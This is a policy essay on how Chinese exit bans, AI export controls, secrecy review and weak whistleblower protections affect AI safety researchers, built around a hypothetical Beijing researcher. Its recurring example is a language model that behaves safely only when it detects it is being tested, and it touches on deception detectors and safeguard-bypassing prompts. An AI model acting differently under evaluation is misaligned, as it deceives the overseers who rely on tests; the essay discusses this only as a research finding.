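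The export-control ground requires that the citizen has violated a relevant rule and that the violation "may endanger" the country's industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another responsible department of the State Council decides. Article 4 requires an earlier penalty for immigration offences, but it does not mention any prior fine, conviction or formal finding for export-control violations. A department could therefore read it as allowing a ban based on its own view that a violation took place.

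The lack of a time limit on bans for exporting controlled technology, such as an algorithm, is also unusual within the article, which requires bans for illegal entry to end within three years of the penalty. The drafters may have wanted the ban to last as long as an investigation takes or until the technology loses its value, but the text requires neither. A Greenberg Traurig analysis in the National Law Review (2026) found that the authorities had issued no implementing rules on how long the ban should last.

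Article 6 requires the authority that imposes an exit ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons, legal basis and available remedies. This applies to all lawful exit bans, including those under older laws. But the authority need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Border officers pass on only what the authority has put in its notice to them. Because the export-control ground itself concerns security, officials could easily use the exception to withhold an explanation when a researcher most needs one.

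The Chinese text requires the authority to notify the immigration service promptly and to inform the person. It does not require the written notice to come before a ban takes effect, although Song and Guan say it must. A traveller could therefore first hear of a ban at the airport, even when no security exception applies. The National Law Review also warns that employees may get no advance notice.

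Article 6 refers to "avenues of redress" without naming any. China's general statutes on administrative review and litigation would be the obvious route. A person without a written decision would struggle to use them, because she might not know which department had acted or on what grounds.

### Which AI technologies count

A researcher's risk of an export-control ban depends partly on China's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the version from July 2025, when the ministries added battery manufacturing technologies. According to The Straits Times, Beijing added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

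The October 2026 draft would go much further by restricting the core technology of the largest and highest-ranked models. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists the other AI entries.

The proposed prohibitions cover models that are trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in China's data security rules, and then used to provide services. They also cover powerful agents built mainly for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure, and some detectors of AI-generated content. These detectors would be covered if they had at least 95 per cent accuracy and recall (the share of fakes caught) and mainly protected China's cross-border data. Models trained on "important data" and some tools for finding software vulnerabilities would need an export licence.

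The commerce ministry's explanation does not treat access to a large model through an app, a website or a programming interface as an export of the model, so a safety researcher's foreign colleagues could query a Chinese model through its public service. Sending them the weights, or installing a restricted model on their university's servers, would need a licence. The exemption for technology that is already public would not cover the first release of a new model, although the draft proposes automatic licensing for open-source releases.

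The interim duty to register exports already applies to transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put a listed technology under foreign control. Failure to register could itself count as a violation under Article 4, because the article refers broadly to rules on technology imports and exports. This is an inference from the wording, and no public case has tested it.

In version B, where a private company has not released the model, the Beijing researcher's clearest risk would be taking a checkpoint abroad for a colleague to test. Lending him a copy may not count as a licence or a transfer of ownership, so the current registration duty might not apply. If the draft becomes law, she would need an export licence to move the checkpoint of a large enough model. Her test logs are a harder case, because they record the model's answers and may contain none of its weights or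 code.

A researcher could also export technology without carrying anything abroad. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation might transfer controlled technology. A talk on a general fault in language models probably wouldn't, but detailed answers about how the company trained its model might.

The catalogue can also grow without any change to Order No. 841. Martin reports in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* that on 30 November the commerce ministry announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots and related software. Each new entry would put more engineers at risk of an exit ban if they broke the rules for exporting that item.

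### Occupation and official discretion

Chinese lawyers differ over how far Order No. 841 restricts travel by people who merely work on sensitive technology. Song and Guan read Article 4 as requiring an actual violation, so the authorities may not bar someone "solely by reason of his or her occupation or employer". On this reading, the order would not restrict travel by a DeepSeek researcher who has exported nothing controlled. The National Law Review also says that the order does not directly limit travel by researchers or engineers.

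In comments to the Financial Times relayed by Macau Daily Times, Dai Menghao, a trade compliance partner at the law firm King & Wood, said the order gave the authorities a clearer route to impose exit bans on people at private companies. He said the words "may endanger" left officials considerable room for judgement.

The two views are compatible because they concern different parts of the test. Song and Guan are right that Article 4 requires a violation, and a lawyer could use that to challenge a ban based only on someone's job title. Dai's point applies once officials believe a violation has occurred. They must then judge a possible future danger, but the order does not define industrial or technological security or set a standard of proof.

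The violation requirement also offers limited protection, because the commerce ministry helps write the export catalogue, interprets it and can decide on the ban. Even if the ministry could not show a violation, another State Council department could still use Article 12(5) of the older law, which requires only a possible danger to national security and interests. An official who thought an AI researcher knew too much to be allowed to leave would find that wording easier to apply than Article 4.

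Officials describe their aims more narrowly. In a joint explanation that Xinhua published, the justice and public security ministries and the immigration administration cited overseas gambling, telecommunications fraud and illegal transfers of technology. They also stressed the duty to explain exit bans. Song and Guan likewise conclude that the order aims to balance openness and security, not to tighten limits on movement. But they advise companies to keep written records of what key technical staff may discuss abroad, and say that AI researchers need particular attention. A cautious employer following that advice would restrict some trips that the order permits.

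### From advice to approval lists

Travel controls on AI staff have tightened in stages since 2025, according to press reports. In March of that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, officials feared that travellers might leak sensitive information, that American companies might buy valuable technology, or that the United States might detain executives to gain diplomatic leverage. Officials wanted people to visit the United States and allied countries only when absolutely necessary, but did not forbid such trips.

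Accounts of DeepSeek staff surrendering their passports came out around the same time. People who spoke to Bloomberg in 2026 said some engineers at private companies also had to report foreign trips to the authorities, though they did not necessarily need permission. Having to report a trip is much less restrictive than needing approval to leave, but it gives officials a record of who travels where, which they could later use to draw up a list.

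In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that agencies had begun to require people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. According to The Straits Times' version of the report, similar controls had long applied to prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, so the change was to extend them to the private sector. That version does not include the number of people or a list of the posts affected. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg.

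In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. According to the Business Times' version, relatives need Beijing's approval even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already notified several people. It was unclear whether the requirement covered the families of everyone on the list. The authorities planned to add more people over time.

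Besides restricting holidays, the family rule can deter a researcher from leaving China for good. A researcher whose partner and children can leave freely could take a job abroad and have them join her, or decide not to return from a conference. If they need permission too, she risks a long separation by doing either. Nothing in Order No. 841 explains the rule. Song and Guan, writing about applications for foreign nationality or residence, find that the order does not automatically extend its restrictions to a person's relatives.

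The evidence for the approval lists is fairly good but narrow. The May and September reports both come from Bloomberg and rely on several unnamed people, whose accounts are specific and consistent. No official document has become public, and other outlets' later references to the controls may just repeat Bloomberg. For example, Singh's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows* cites a CNBC report that Beijing had restricted travel by technology professionals whose departure could threaten national security, but gives no further detail.

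Some pressure on travellers is even less formal. Macau Daily Times relays the case of a lecturer in Guangzhou who cancelled a visit to the United States after a telephone warning from someone who claimed to represent the immigration authorities. He lost about $2,000. He had no written decision to appeal against and apparently no proof that the call was official. His case predates Order No. 841, and nothing in the account suggests that he worked on AI.

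### Developments since October 2026

On 30 November, the US government warned American companies about six recent Chinese decrees, including Order No. 841. According to the summary in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), the warning correctly states that the order authorises exit bans on Chinese citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules. The Korea Times' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026) reports that the warning mentions travel disruption for both Chinese and foreign staff. Under the order, exit bans apply only to Chinese citizens, while foreigners can be refused visas or barred from entry.

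The warning is not independent evidence of how China uses the order, because the United States wants American companies to reconsider their exposure to China. The published summaries mention no Chinese researcher barred under Article 4. China accused the United States of "smearing" its business environment, according to ABC News' *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* (2026).

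New rules on outbound investment followed on 1 December. Singh reports that they expand the range of deals that Chinese investors must report or submit for approval, including investments through companies they control overseas. The consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the rules are also meant to stop critical technology and talent, including in AI, from moving abroad. The rules do not require individual researchers to ask permission before travelling, but a founder who wanted to move a laboratory to Singapore might now need to clear the investment, the technology and her own trip with different authorities.

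The controls may be driving away some of the people they are meant to keep. Hindustan Times reports that several new arrivals in Singapore cited the travel restrictions on relatives as a reason for not returning to China, and one called life there "suffocating". These accounts come from a few people who had already left, so they don't indicate how many others the restrictions have kept in China. Bloomberg expected the rules to make engineers with global ambitions choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. A young safety researcher who wants to work with foreign groups may be safest leaving before her work becomes important enough to put her on a list.

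### What remains unknown about the lists

No public source gives the number of people who need exit approval. The reports mention founders, researchers and executives at a handful of companies, so the list could include anywhere from a few dozen people to several thousand. The authorities plan to add names, so any figure would probably soon be out of date.

It is also unknown whether the lists include safety researchers. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, and someone who tests an unreleased flagship model could qualify because she knows its abilities and weak points. A theorist who works only with open models seems a less likely choice. But officials could list a well-known academic for her reputation or influence on policy, and the older controls on prominent university researchers may already apply to her.

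The legal basis for the lists is the largest gap in what is known. Officials may be treating the people listed as secret-related personnel, who clearly need exit approval by law. But those people would have to hold posts involving state secrets, and Bloomberg's reports do not mention vetting, undertakings or separation periods. Order No. 841 is unlikely to be the basis, because the lists predate it and, as Song and Guan note, it does not create a general system of exit approval. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets departments ban people from leaving, so officials could use the threat of a ban to make people ask permission first. Or the lists may have no legal basis and rely only on pressure through employers that depend on the government's goodwill.

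The type of restriction would determine what happens to a listed researcher who goes to the airport without permission. If she is classed as secret-related personnel, she has broken her secrecy duties. If a department has issued a formal ban, border officers will stop her, and she should normally be entitled to written reasons. If there is only an informal instruction, Song and Guan's account implies that border officers have no legal ground to hold her, although her employer might still punish her when she returns.

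## Publishing once work is classified

Chinese secrecy rules control publication separately from travel, because a paper can leave the country even when its author can't. People with access to state secrets must pass a confidentiality review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or give a talk. If the reviewer finds a state secret, the author must remove it or wait for the state to declassify it. Reviewers may also hold back papers that contain no secret, because the rules punish a leak much more clearly than an unnecessary refusal.

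### From draft to clearance

The main duties come from the 2015 provisions on secrecy in science and technology. Article 29 requires secret-related personnel to complete a review before any public act such as publishing a paper, applying for a patent or joining an academic exchange. Because this duty depends on the person's role, a safety tester with a post in a classified project would need clearance even for a paper about an open model. Article 34 requires the organisation carrying out a classified project to review the project's papers, patent applications and publicity in advance.

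Article 30 bars state secrets from open lectures and joint research, public exhibitions, the internet, and openly published journals and books. It makes no exception for secret findings that the public needs to know, so a reviewer cannot authorise their release. Only the body that classified a secret, or that body's superior, can declassify it early.

Researchers without access to secrets may face a review too. Article 35 of the State Secrets Law requires state bodies and units involved with state secrets to review whatever they plan to make public, and the State Council's regulation requires them to review each item before release. Neither text mentions academic papers, but some universities routinely review them. The law and regulation don't seem to apply to a private company that has never handled a state secret.

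Beijing Institute of Technology (2025), in *公开发表著作和论文保密审查备案流程*, describes the steps for papers and books by its own researchers:

1. The first author fills in a review form and takes it to the department's classification officer for approval.
2. The author uploads the signed form and the full text to a university website, with the names of all the authors and details of the publication.
3. The university's secrecy office checks the submission. If it approves, the author can download a numbered, watermarked certificate after midnight.

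The guide does not limit this procedure to classified projects. But the university does a lot of defence research, so it may be stricter than other universities.

Some journals ask for proof of secrecy review. The *Journal of Radars* has a certificate (*保密审查证明*) in which the first author's institution declares that the text, figures, data, algorithms and publicity material contain no secrets. *Systems Engineering and Electronics* asks for a stamped review form (*保密审查单*) but also accepts an undertaking signed by every author. Both journals cover subjects with military uses, so they are weak evidence of what AI journals require. A safety researcher submitting to an international conference is more likely to face this review at her own university.

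### What reviewers look for

A reviewer has to compare the paper with the official lists of secrets and, for a classified project, with the core points its managers have marked. In an AI safety paper, the obvious things to check would be the model's name and size, its exact test scores, the prompts that made it misbehave, and any account of its training. The acknowledgements could also disclose a secret if they named a project whose existence was secret.

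Some institutions also review whether information is suitable for release, which is a broader test than whether it is secret. Guangdong Polytechnic Normal University's 2012 review rules cover both, and their aims include protecting economic security, social stability and the stability of the college itself. Northwest A&F University's secrecy rules recognise "internal matters", which are not state secrets but which the university considers unfit to publish for a time. These are only two universities' rules, and the Guangdong ones concern institutional information in general, but a reviewer applying such rules could stop a paper merely because it would embarrass someone.

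### Why a cautious reviewer refuses

Reviewers, much like the officers who classify secrets, face greater risks for being too lenient than for being too strict. Under Article 67 of the State Council's regulation, if an institution publishes a state secret without a review, or after a lax one, and a leak results, the managers and staff directly responsible face discipline, or prosecution if their conduct amounts to a crime. A reviewer who declines to clear a paper has not classified anything, so even the limited penalties for needless classification may not apply.

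The regulation also makes secrecy work part of each employee's annual assessment, and the 2015 provisions call for commending people who do it well. Neither text offers a reward for clearing a valuable paper quickly or sets a deadline for the review. A reviewer who doesn't understand a paper on the internal workings of language models can ask for more time without penalty, even if the delay makes the author miss a conference.

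Article 26 of the regulation lets an institution challenge a classification, first with the body that made it and then with the secrecy administration. It gives individuals no such right, so an author who disagrees would have to persuade her employer to object. Until the dispute is resolved, the institution must protect the material at the highest level that any side has proposed.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese universities err towards secrecy. An investigator of leaked theses complained in 2015 that universities were careless in deciding what to classify, and considered needless classification a worse problem than failing to classify real secrets. Leaks also give reviewers a reason to be cautious. In one case, a university kept a master's thesis secret for five years and then put it on its library website. The student's employer, whose secrets the thesis contained, later assessed it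 and found that it still counted as secret.

But universities and companies want publications for their rankings, recruitment and reputation, which limits how cautious secrecy reviewers can be. Mainland Chinese institutions publish a great deal at the leading AI conferences, so these reviewers must be clearing most AI papers or not seeing them at all. They would probably feel the most pressure to refuse work that came from a classified project or reported something alarming.

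### Delay, cuts and suppression

A review can delay a paper, remove details from it or suppress it. A delay of a few weeks matters little for a theory paper, but more for one that describes a fault in a model people are already using. Delays of years are normal for graduate students who work on secret projects. Under Zhengzhou University's 2015 rules, a thesis at the lowest secrecy level stays closed for five to ten years, and one at the middle level for ten to twenty.

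*涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理办法*, national measures issued in 2016, tell universities to strictly limit the number of students with access to secrets and normally to let them see only those at the lowest level of classification. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tells supervisors to divide a secret project so that each student sees as little of it as possible. This protects the student's chance of publishing, but it would hinder some safety work, because a student who sees a model's answers but not its training records may be unable to explain why the model misbehaves.

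Removing details can let an author publish part of a paper. The paper could report that a large language model behaved better when it detected that it was being tested, but leave out the model's name, the prompts and the scores. Other developers would know to look for the same fault in their own models, but they could not check the original result.

When work is suppressed entirely, readers can't tell that anything is missing. Other groups may spend months repeating it, and the published record can become misleading. If reviewers cleared reassuring results about a model and blocked alarming ones, readers would think the model was safer than it was. Nobody has shown that this is happening in Chinese AI research, and it would be hard to detect from outside.

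### Patents

A patent normally gives its owner exclusive rights in exchange for publishing the invention. Secret inventions cannot be published, so China also grants secret patents, which it does not publish. Under Article 39 of the 2015 provisions, the owner of a scientific secret at the lower two levels can apply for a secret patent with the consent of the body that classified it. The owner can apply for an ordinary patent only after the secret is declassified. A top secret invention cannot receive either kind of patent.

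If a classified programme invented a tool that detects when a model is deceiving its operators, a secret patent would record who invented it, but other developers could not read about the tool or use it. China's Patent Law also requires a confidentiality examination before anyone applies abroad for a patent on an invention made in China, even if the invention is unclassified.

### Credit for unpublished work

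Scientists usually need publications to win promotion, so secrecy could harm their careers. Article 38 of the 2015 provisions tries to prevent this. When institutions award prizes, honours or professional titles, they may not penalise the developers of a secret result because it is unsuitable for publication. If secrecy keeps a paper out of open journals, the institutions concerned must assess its real quality objectively and fairly.

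This is a substantial promise, and a scientist in a well-funded secret programme might do better under it than in an ordinary university post. But Article 38 does not specify who should assess a paper that few people are allowed to read, or what a scientist can do if her institution ignores the rule. It also does not bind employers abroad, and a researcher who spent eight years on secret work would have little to show a foreign university.

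Article 38 also protects only the researcher's career, and a fair grade from an internal committee does not replace the other benefits of publication. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. The Beijing researcher thinks that her model behaves safely only when it detects a test, but an outside reader might notice that her test-like requests were also longer or more polite than the others, which could explain the difference. Other laboratories can also repeat a published experiment on their own models to find out whether the fault is common.

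A secret programme could replace part of what researchers lose when they cannot publish openly. Article 33 allows secret scientific meetings on suitable premises, where cleared colleagues could criticise each other's work. But these colleagues may share an employer, assumptions and an interest in the programme's success. Passing the result to another Chinese laboratory is slow, because Article 35 requires approval from the body that classified it and a secrecy agreement with the recipient.

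### Central review of COVID-19 papers

China's controls on COVID-19 research in 2020 are the best-documented recent case of the central government reviewing papers on one sensitive subject. That April, CNN reported on notices that Fudan University and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan had posted online and then removed. Under the notices, a paper on the origin of the virus had to pass the university's academic committee and go to the education ministry, which forwarded it to a task force under the State Council. Researchers could submit the paper to a journal only after the task force replied. Other papers on COVID-19 needed only the university's approval, but the committee had to consider both the work's academic value and whether the timing was right.

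The Associated Press published further internal documents that December. A State Council task force notice from early March was among them, and it required researchers to coordinate publication under central direction. Under the notice, people who published without permission and caused serious social harm would be held accountable. Officials could control papers this way without classifying each one as a state secret.

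The Associated Press found that the flow of Chinese papers slowed sharply after the order. The clearest example is research on the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Scientists from China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention began taking samples there on 1 January 2020. They did not post their main analysis until February 2022, and *Nature* published it in April 2023. By then nobody could return to the market to collect other samples a critic might have asked for.

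The scientists may have had other reasons for taking two years, and outsiders cannot count the papers that the task force stopped. The controls also did not close the whole field, since Chinese researchers kept publishing many clinical studies of COVID-19. Still, the case shows that central officials can bring one topic under review within weeks. A similar order on AI systems escaping human control would be easy to write, though there is no public evidence that officials have considered one.

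### What secrecy did to American inventors

Better measurements of how secrecy affects later research come from the United States. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order halted examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. When the war ended, the office cancelled nearly all the orders at once. Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, used this sudden change to study secrecy's effects in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019).

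Gross found that the orders kept the technology out of public view but also appeared to reduce and delay inventions that built on it. In the published version of the study, he reports that companies that received orders moved their patenting away from the affected types of technology until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders had ended (Gross, 2023).

ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports another of his findings, that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940. An invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months, so the gap is consistent with longer secrecy doing more damage. The comparison does not prove this on its own, because inventions from the end of the war may have differed in other ways.

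Gross studied patents in wartime America, and secrecy could affect safety papers in China differently. Companies lost the chance to sell an invention, which matters less to an academic. But researchers also choose subjects partly by what they can publish. If the state classified a young scientist's first important result, she might move to a subject less likely to be classified and stay there, even after the result was declassified. Chinese institutions can also keep a result secret for up to ten years even at the lowest level of classification, about twice as long as any of the wartime orders could have lasted.

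### How American pre-publication review differs

The United States also reviews what people with access to secrets want to publish. To get that access, many intelligence officers agree to submit relevant writing for the rest of their lives. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

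American reviewers have much the same reason to be cautious as Chinese reviewers. Five former officials challenged the American review system in court as slow and arbitrary, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2021.

The main difference is that, after a refusal, an American author can make the government justify each deletion to a judge, while the Chinese provisions leave the decision with the author's employer and the secrecy authorities. In 1972, a federal appeals court required the CIA to respond to a former officer's submissions within 30 days. Another appeals court ruled in 1983 that the agency could not censor unclassified material and that judges should examine its reasons for classifying the rest. Judges usually defer to the agency, though, and a lawsuit can take years.

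### The Beijing researcher's paper

The following table applies the rules to the three versions of the researcher's case. The outcomes are inferences.

| Version | Paper | Model weights | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: openly released model | Probably cleared, perhaps after a delay | Already public | Publishable unless it draws on secret material |
| B: private, unclassified model | Needs the company's consent; details probably removed | The company decides, subject to export rules | Same as the paper |
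| C: classified programme | Probably suppressed | Secret | Secret if it comes from the programme's data |

In version A, she can publish without breaking Article 30 because neither the model nor her experiment is secret. Her university may still require a certificate, and a nervous reviewer could ask her to leave out the developer's name or the most effective prompts. She could answer that a foreign group might find the same fault and publish first.

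In version B, the company is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the secrecy office. Her contract lets it refuse consent to publish, and outsiders could not tell whether it did so to protect its reputation or national security. As a compromise, she could publish the method and the general result after the company has fixed the fault. If she has a co-author at a university, the university may also want to review the paper.

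In version C, the organisation running the project would have to review her paper under Article 34, and would find secrets in almost every table. She might suggest repeating the experiment on an open model, so that the results would contain none of the programme's data. A careful reviewer could still object that, if people knew where she worked, her choice of experiment might reveal what she had seen there.

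The programme's managers could decide that the public should know about the fault. The State Secrets Law treats some matters as declassified as soon as an institution officially publishes them. That rule covers matters an institution classified while making decisions and handling its affairs, so it may not cover research results. If it doesn't, the managers could use ordinary early declassification, provided they judged that publication would do no harm. Either way, she could not make the decision herself.

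### Weights and test sets

Releasing a model's weights is riskier than publishing a paper about it, because a reviewer cannot remove the sensitive parts of the weights. A paper can describe a model's faults without enabling anyone to run it, while anyone who has the weights can use, study and retrain the model. If the weights were a state secret, a Chinese website hosting them would also have duties under the State Secrets Law, which requires network operators to stop transmitting information they suspect discloses a secret, keep the records and report it to the authorities.

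For an unclassified model, the export rules are the more immediate concern. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, warned companies in November 2026 not to treat the draft's proposed exemptions and automatic licences as already in force. ChinaTalk found no precedent in earlier revisions of the catalogue for the interim duty to register exports, and thinks officials are using this duty to collect data before deciding what to license. Registration therefore gives the ministry a record of open releases even when it does not stop them.

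The draft could also apply to some papers, because it covers architecture and training methods as well as weights. A safety paper that described the training process in detail to explain a model's fault might disclose controlled technology, but a table of the model's answers probably would not.

Safety researchers often have good reasons to keep test questions private. If a developer trains a model on published questions, the model can learn to pass the test without becoming safer. Researchers therefore often publish the method and a few examples, and keep the remaining questions for later use. A secrecy reviewer might ask for the same questions to be withheld, and readers could not tell why they were missing. Readers could ask whether an independent group had been able to run the full test. A researcher who holds the questions privately can allow that, but not if the state has classified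 them.

Some tests of a model's abilities require an agent that attacks a computer system by itself. Colville notes that the draft's export ban on AI that is highly successful at cyberattacks would exempt only systems already in the public domain. A researcher who built such an agent might be free to publish her test scores but not the agent.

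## Raising concerns inside and outside the system

A researcher who cannot publish a finding may still be able to warn someone about it. In version C, where the Beijing researcher's model belongs to a classified programme, Chinese law lets her warn colleagues and managers who already have access to the secret. Anyone else, including an official in another ministry, needs clearance before she can warn them. She can go to prison for telling the public or a foreigner, even if she is right about the danger.

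| Act in version C | What the law permits | What it requires or punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a superior | Allowed if the superior may know the secret; otherwise the head of the institution, or someone the head designates, must approve | She must report new secret material, and any leak, to the secrecy office |
| Telling another state body | Allowed with the consent of the body that classified the matter | Telling officials without consent counts as a leak |
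| Disputing the classification | Her institution can object; she can only ask it to | Everyone must protect the material until the dispute ends |
| Telling the public | Allowed only after declassification and a confidentiality review | Up to seven years in prison |
| Telling a foreign body | Allowed only with government approval and a confidentiality agreement | Five years to life in most cases, and death in the gravest |

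### Superiors and other state bodies

The obvious person for a researcher with a concern to tell is her manager, and she can show him the test logs if he is cleared for the project. Going to someone more senior is riskier, because the rules on leak investigations make no exception for senior officials. A minister who isn't approved to see the material is legally an outsider like anyone else.

The reporting duties concern secrecy rather than model safety. Under Article 29 of the 2015 provisions on science and technology, a researcher must tell her institution's secrecy office when she produces something that needs classification or finds that a secret is leaking or may leak. The State Council's 2024 regulation gives an institution 24 hours to report a leak to the secrecy administration. Neither text sets a deadline for reporting that a secret model is dangerous.

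The body that classified the project probably also runs or oversees it. It could refuse consent and so stop a warning about its own work from reaching another state body, such as the internet regulator.

She might avoid this problem by reporting the project to the secrecy administration. Article 61 of the regulation requires the administration to accept citizens' reports of suspected secrecy violations and to protect the people who make them. The 2025 classification rules count needless classification as a violation, so she could arguably report that the project had classified something it should not have. But the administration's job is to protect secrets, and it may have nobody who can judge whether a language model is deceiving its testers.

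China's constitution gives citizens a general right to criticise state bodies and report officials' misconduct, but it also obliges them to keep state secrets. The Criminal Law punishes officials who retaliate against people who use this right. The right would more easily cover a report that an official had falsified a test result than a warning about a fault that nobody had tried to hide.

### Objecting to a classification

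Only a researcher's institution can object to a classification, and the 2015 provisions make no exception for scientific secrets. The classification officer at the body that made the decision handles the objection first. If the dispute then goes to the secrecy administration, the national office decides on top secret matters and anything a central state body has classified, under Article 26 of the State Council's regulation. Provincial offices decide the rest, and an institution can take a provincial decision to the national office.

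The article sets no time limit at any stage, though the same regulation gives the administration only ten working days to decide on matters that no official list covers. A dispute over a test result could therefore last until the model is obsolete.

Her employer may also be the body that classified the result, in which case she needs it to reverse that decision. The yearly review of secrets is a chance to ask for this. Under Article 42 of the 2025 rules, an institution must declassify a matter if current law or state provisions require it to be disclosed or widely known to the public. She could also ask her employer's superior or the science authorities to intervene, since both can tell an institution to correct a mistaken classification. But she would need approval before revealing the secret to them.

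### No public-interest exception

The State Secrets Law has no exception for disclosures that serve the public, and NPC Observer's side-by-side comparison shows that the legislature did not add one in 2024. Article 4 of the current law requires the disclosure of matters that other laws or State Council regulations make public. This requirement binds the institutions that hold the information, but it does not authorise their staff to release it. Article 5 calls for legal action against any act that endangers a state secret.

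A defence lawyer might invoke the Criminal Law's general rule on necessity, which excuses harm a person had to cause to avert a present danger to the public or others. The rule could cover a researcher who leaked a secret after learning that a model was about to disable a hospital's systems. It would be much harder to apply to a fault that might cause harm one day, especially if she had not yet raised it with her superiors. No Chinese court is publicly known to have excused the leak of a scientific secret on this ground.

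### Whistleblowing in safety law and AI rules

Chinese law treats warnings about physical dangers more generously. The Work Safety Law, last amended in 2021, requires workers to report hazards to their managers at once and lets anyone report them to the authorities. Employers may not cut a worker's pay or dismiss her for raising a safety problem, and governments reward people who report major hazards. In September 2019, the State Council also called for a "whistleblower" system to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations and major risks.

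The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets people report officials who fail in their emergency duties, and requires the authorities to keep the reporter's details confidential. Since September 2025, the revised law on infectious diseases has also protected people who report a suspected outbreak from legal liability if investigators rule it out. Similar protection would suit AI safety well, because early signs of dangerous behaviour often have an innocent explanation.

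These laws are poorly suited to AI. A model that hides its behaviour from testers is not clearly a workplace hazard, and it may not count as an emergency until the harm has begun. The laws also do not override the State Secrets Law.

The national AI rules published in 2025 and 2026 do not appear to fill the gap. A new article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger "risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision" (quoted in Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*) but creates no channel for employees. The measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious incidents within hours. They apply once something has gone wrong, so a laboratory finding would not normally trigger them. Rules on AI services also require providers to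 accept complaints from users.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects large AI developers' staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. China has no national equivalent. A researcher in version B, where the model is private and unclassified, would have to rely on general labour and reporting laws.

### Software vulnerabilities as a model

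China already has one detailed system for warnings about technical faults. In July 2021, three government bodies issued rules on software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that attackers can exploit. The rules took effect that September, and *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lists them as part of the current framework.

The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarises the main provisions:

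- A company must report flaws in its own products to the industry ministry within two days.
- Researchers may not publish details before the company has had a reasonable chance to fix the flaw, unless the ministry agrees.
- They may not exaggerate the risk or publish tools for exploiting the flaw.
- They may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

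SESEC, a European project on standards in China, reports that companies must describe the product, the flaw's technical features, and the harm it could do. A company that fails to report or repair a flaw can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, according to the law firm Garrigues.

If officials wrote similar rules for faults in AI models, the Beijing researcher in version B would be better off, because she would know whom to tell and how soon someone would have to act. But her foreign colleague could not receive the details unless his employer had made the model. The limit on publishing could also last a long time, because programmers can often fix a software flaw in days, but nobody has a reliable way to repair a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

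The existing rules may already cover some AI findings, such as the ordinary software vulnerabilities that Z.ai used a model to find. Z.ai has replaced its public ledger of flaws with a promise to publish through state databases. It is less clear whether a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards counts as a vulnerability in a network product.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known case under the vulnerability rules began on 24 November 2021, when Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j. Log4j, which Apache supports, is a free tool that programmers use to record what their software does. Millions of systems contained the tool, and the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Somebody else made the flaw public before Apache had released a fix, which set off a race between attackers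 and defenders.

Chen had followed the usual practice of privately telling the people who could fix the software. But the industry ministry learned of the flaw only on 9 December, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from its partnership on sharing threat information. The company said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was and had not shared the information in time, according to the South China Morning Post.

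The legal basis for the suspension is doubtful. The duty to report flaws within two days applies to a company's own products, and Alibaba did not make Log4j. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* cites the South China Morning Post's point that the rules only "encourage" companies to report flaws in other people's software. The ministry may have relied on the terms of its partnership with Alibaba Cloud, or it may have expected more than the published rules require.

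In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found no public official explanation for the reported sanction against Alibaba. The Chinese ministry gave the board a statement about Log4j but did not answer its question about the company. The board worried that reports of the sanction would deter researchers from warning software makers.

The sanction was mild and applied to the company. No public report describes any punishment of Chen. Still, a manager at another company could reasonably conclude that telling the ministry late was riskier than telling the foreign developer late.

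### Where the reports went

The fullest study of the rules' effects is *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), which examines a public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. The database published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022.

Part of the fall could reflect delay, since the database can no longer publish a flaw before a fix exists. Cary and Del Rosso argue that the delayed flaws should have appeared once companies fixed them, but did not. They infer that the ministry was not passing reports on to the companies. They also cite one foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry, received no reports from others in return, and saw a sharp fall in reports from China. Readers cannot check that account because it rests on private information.

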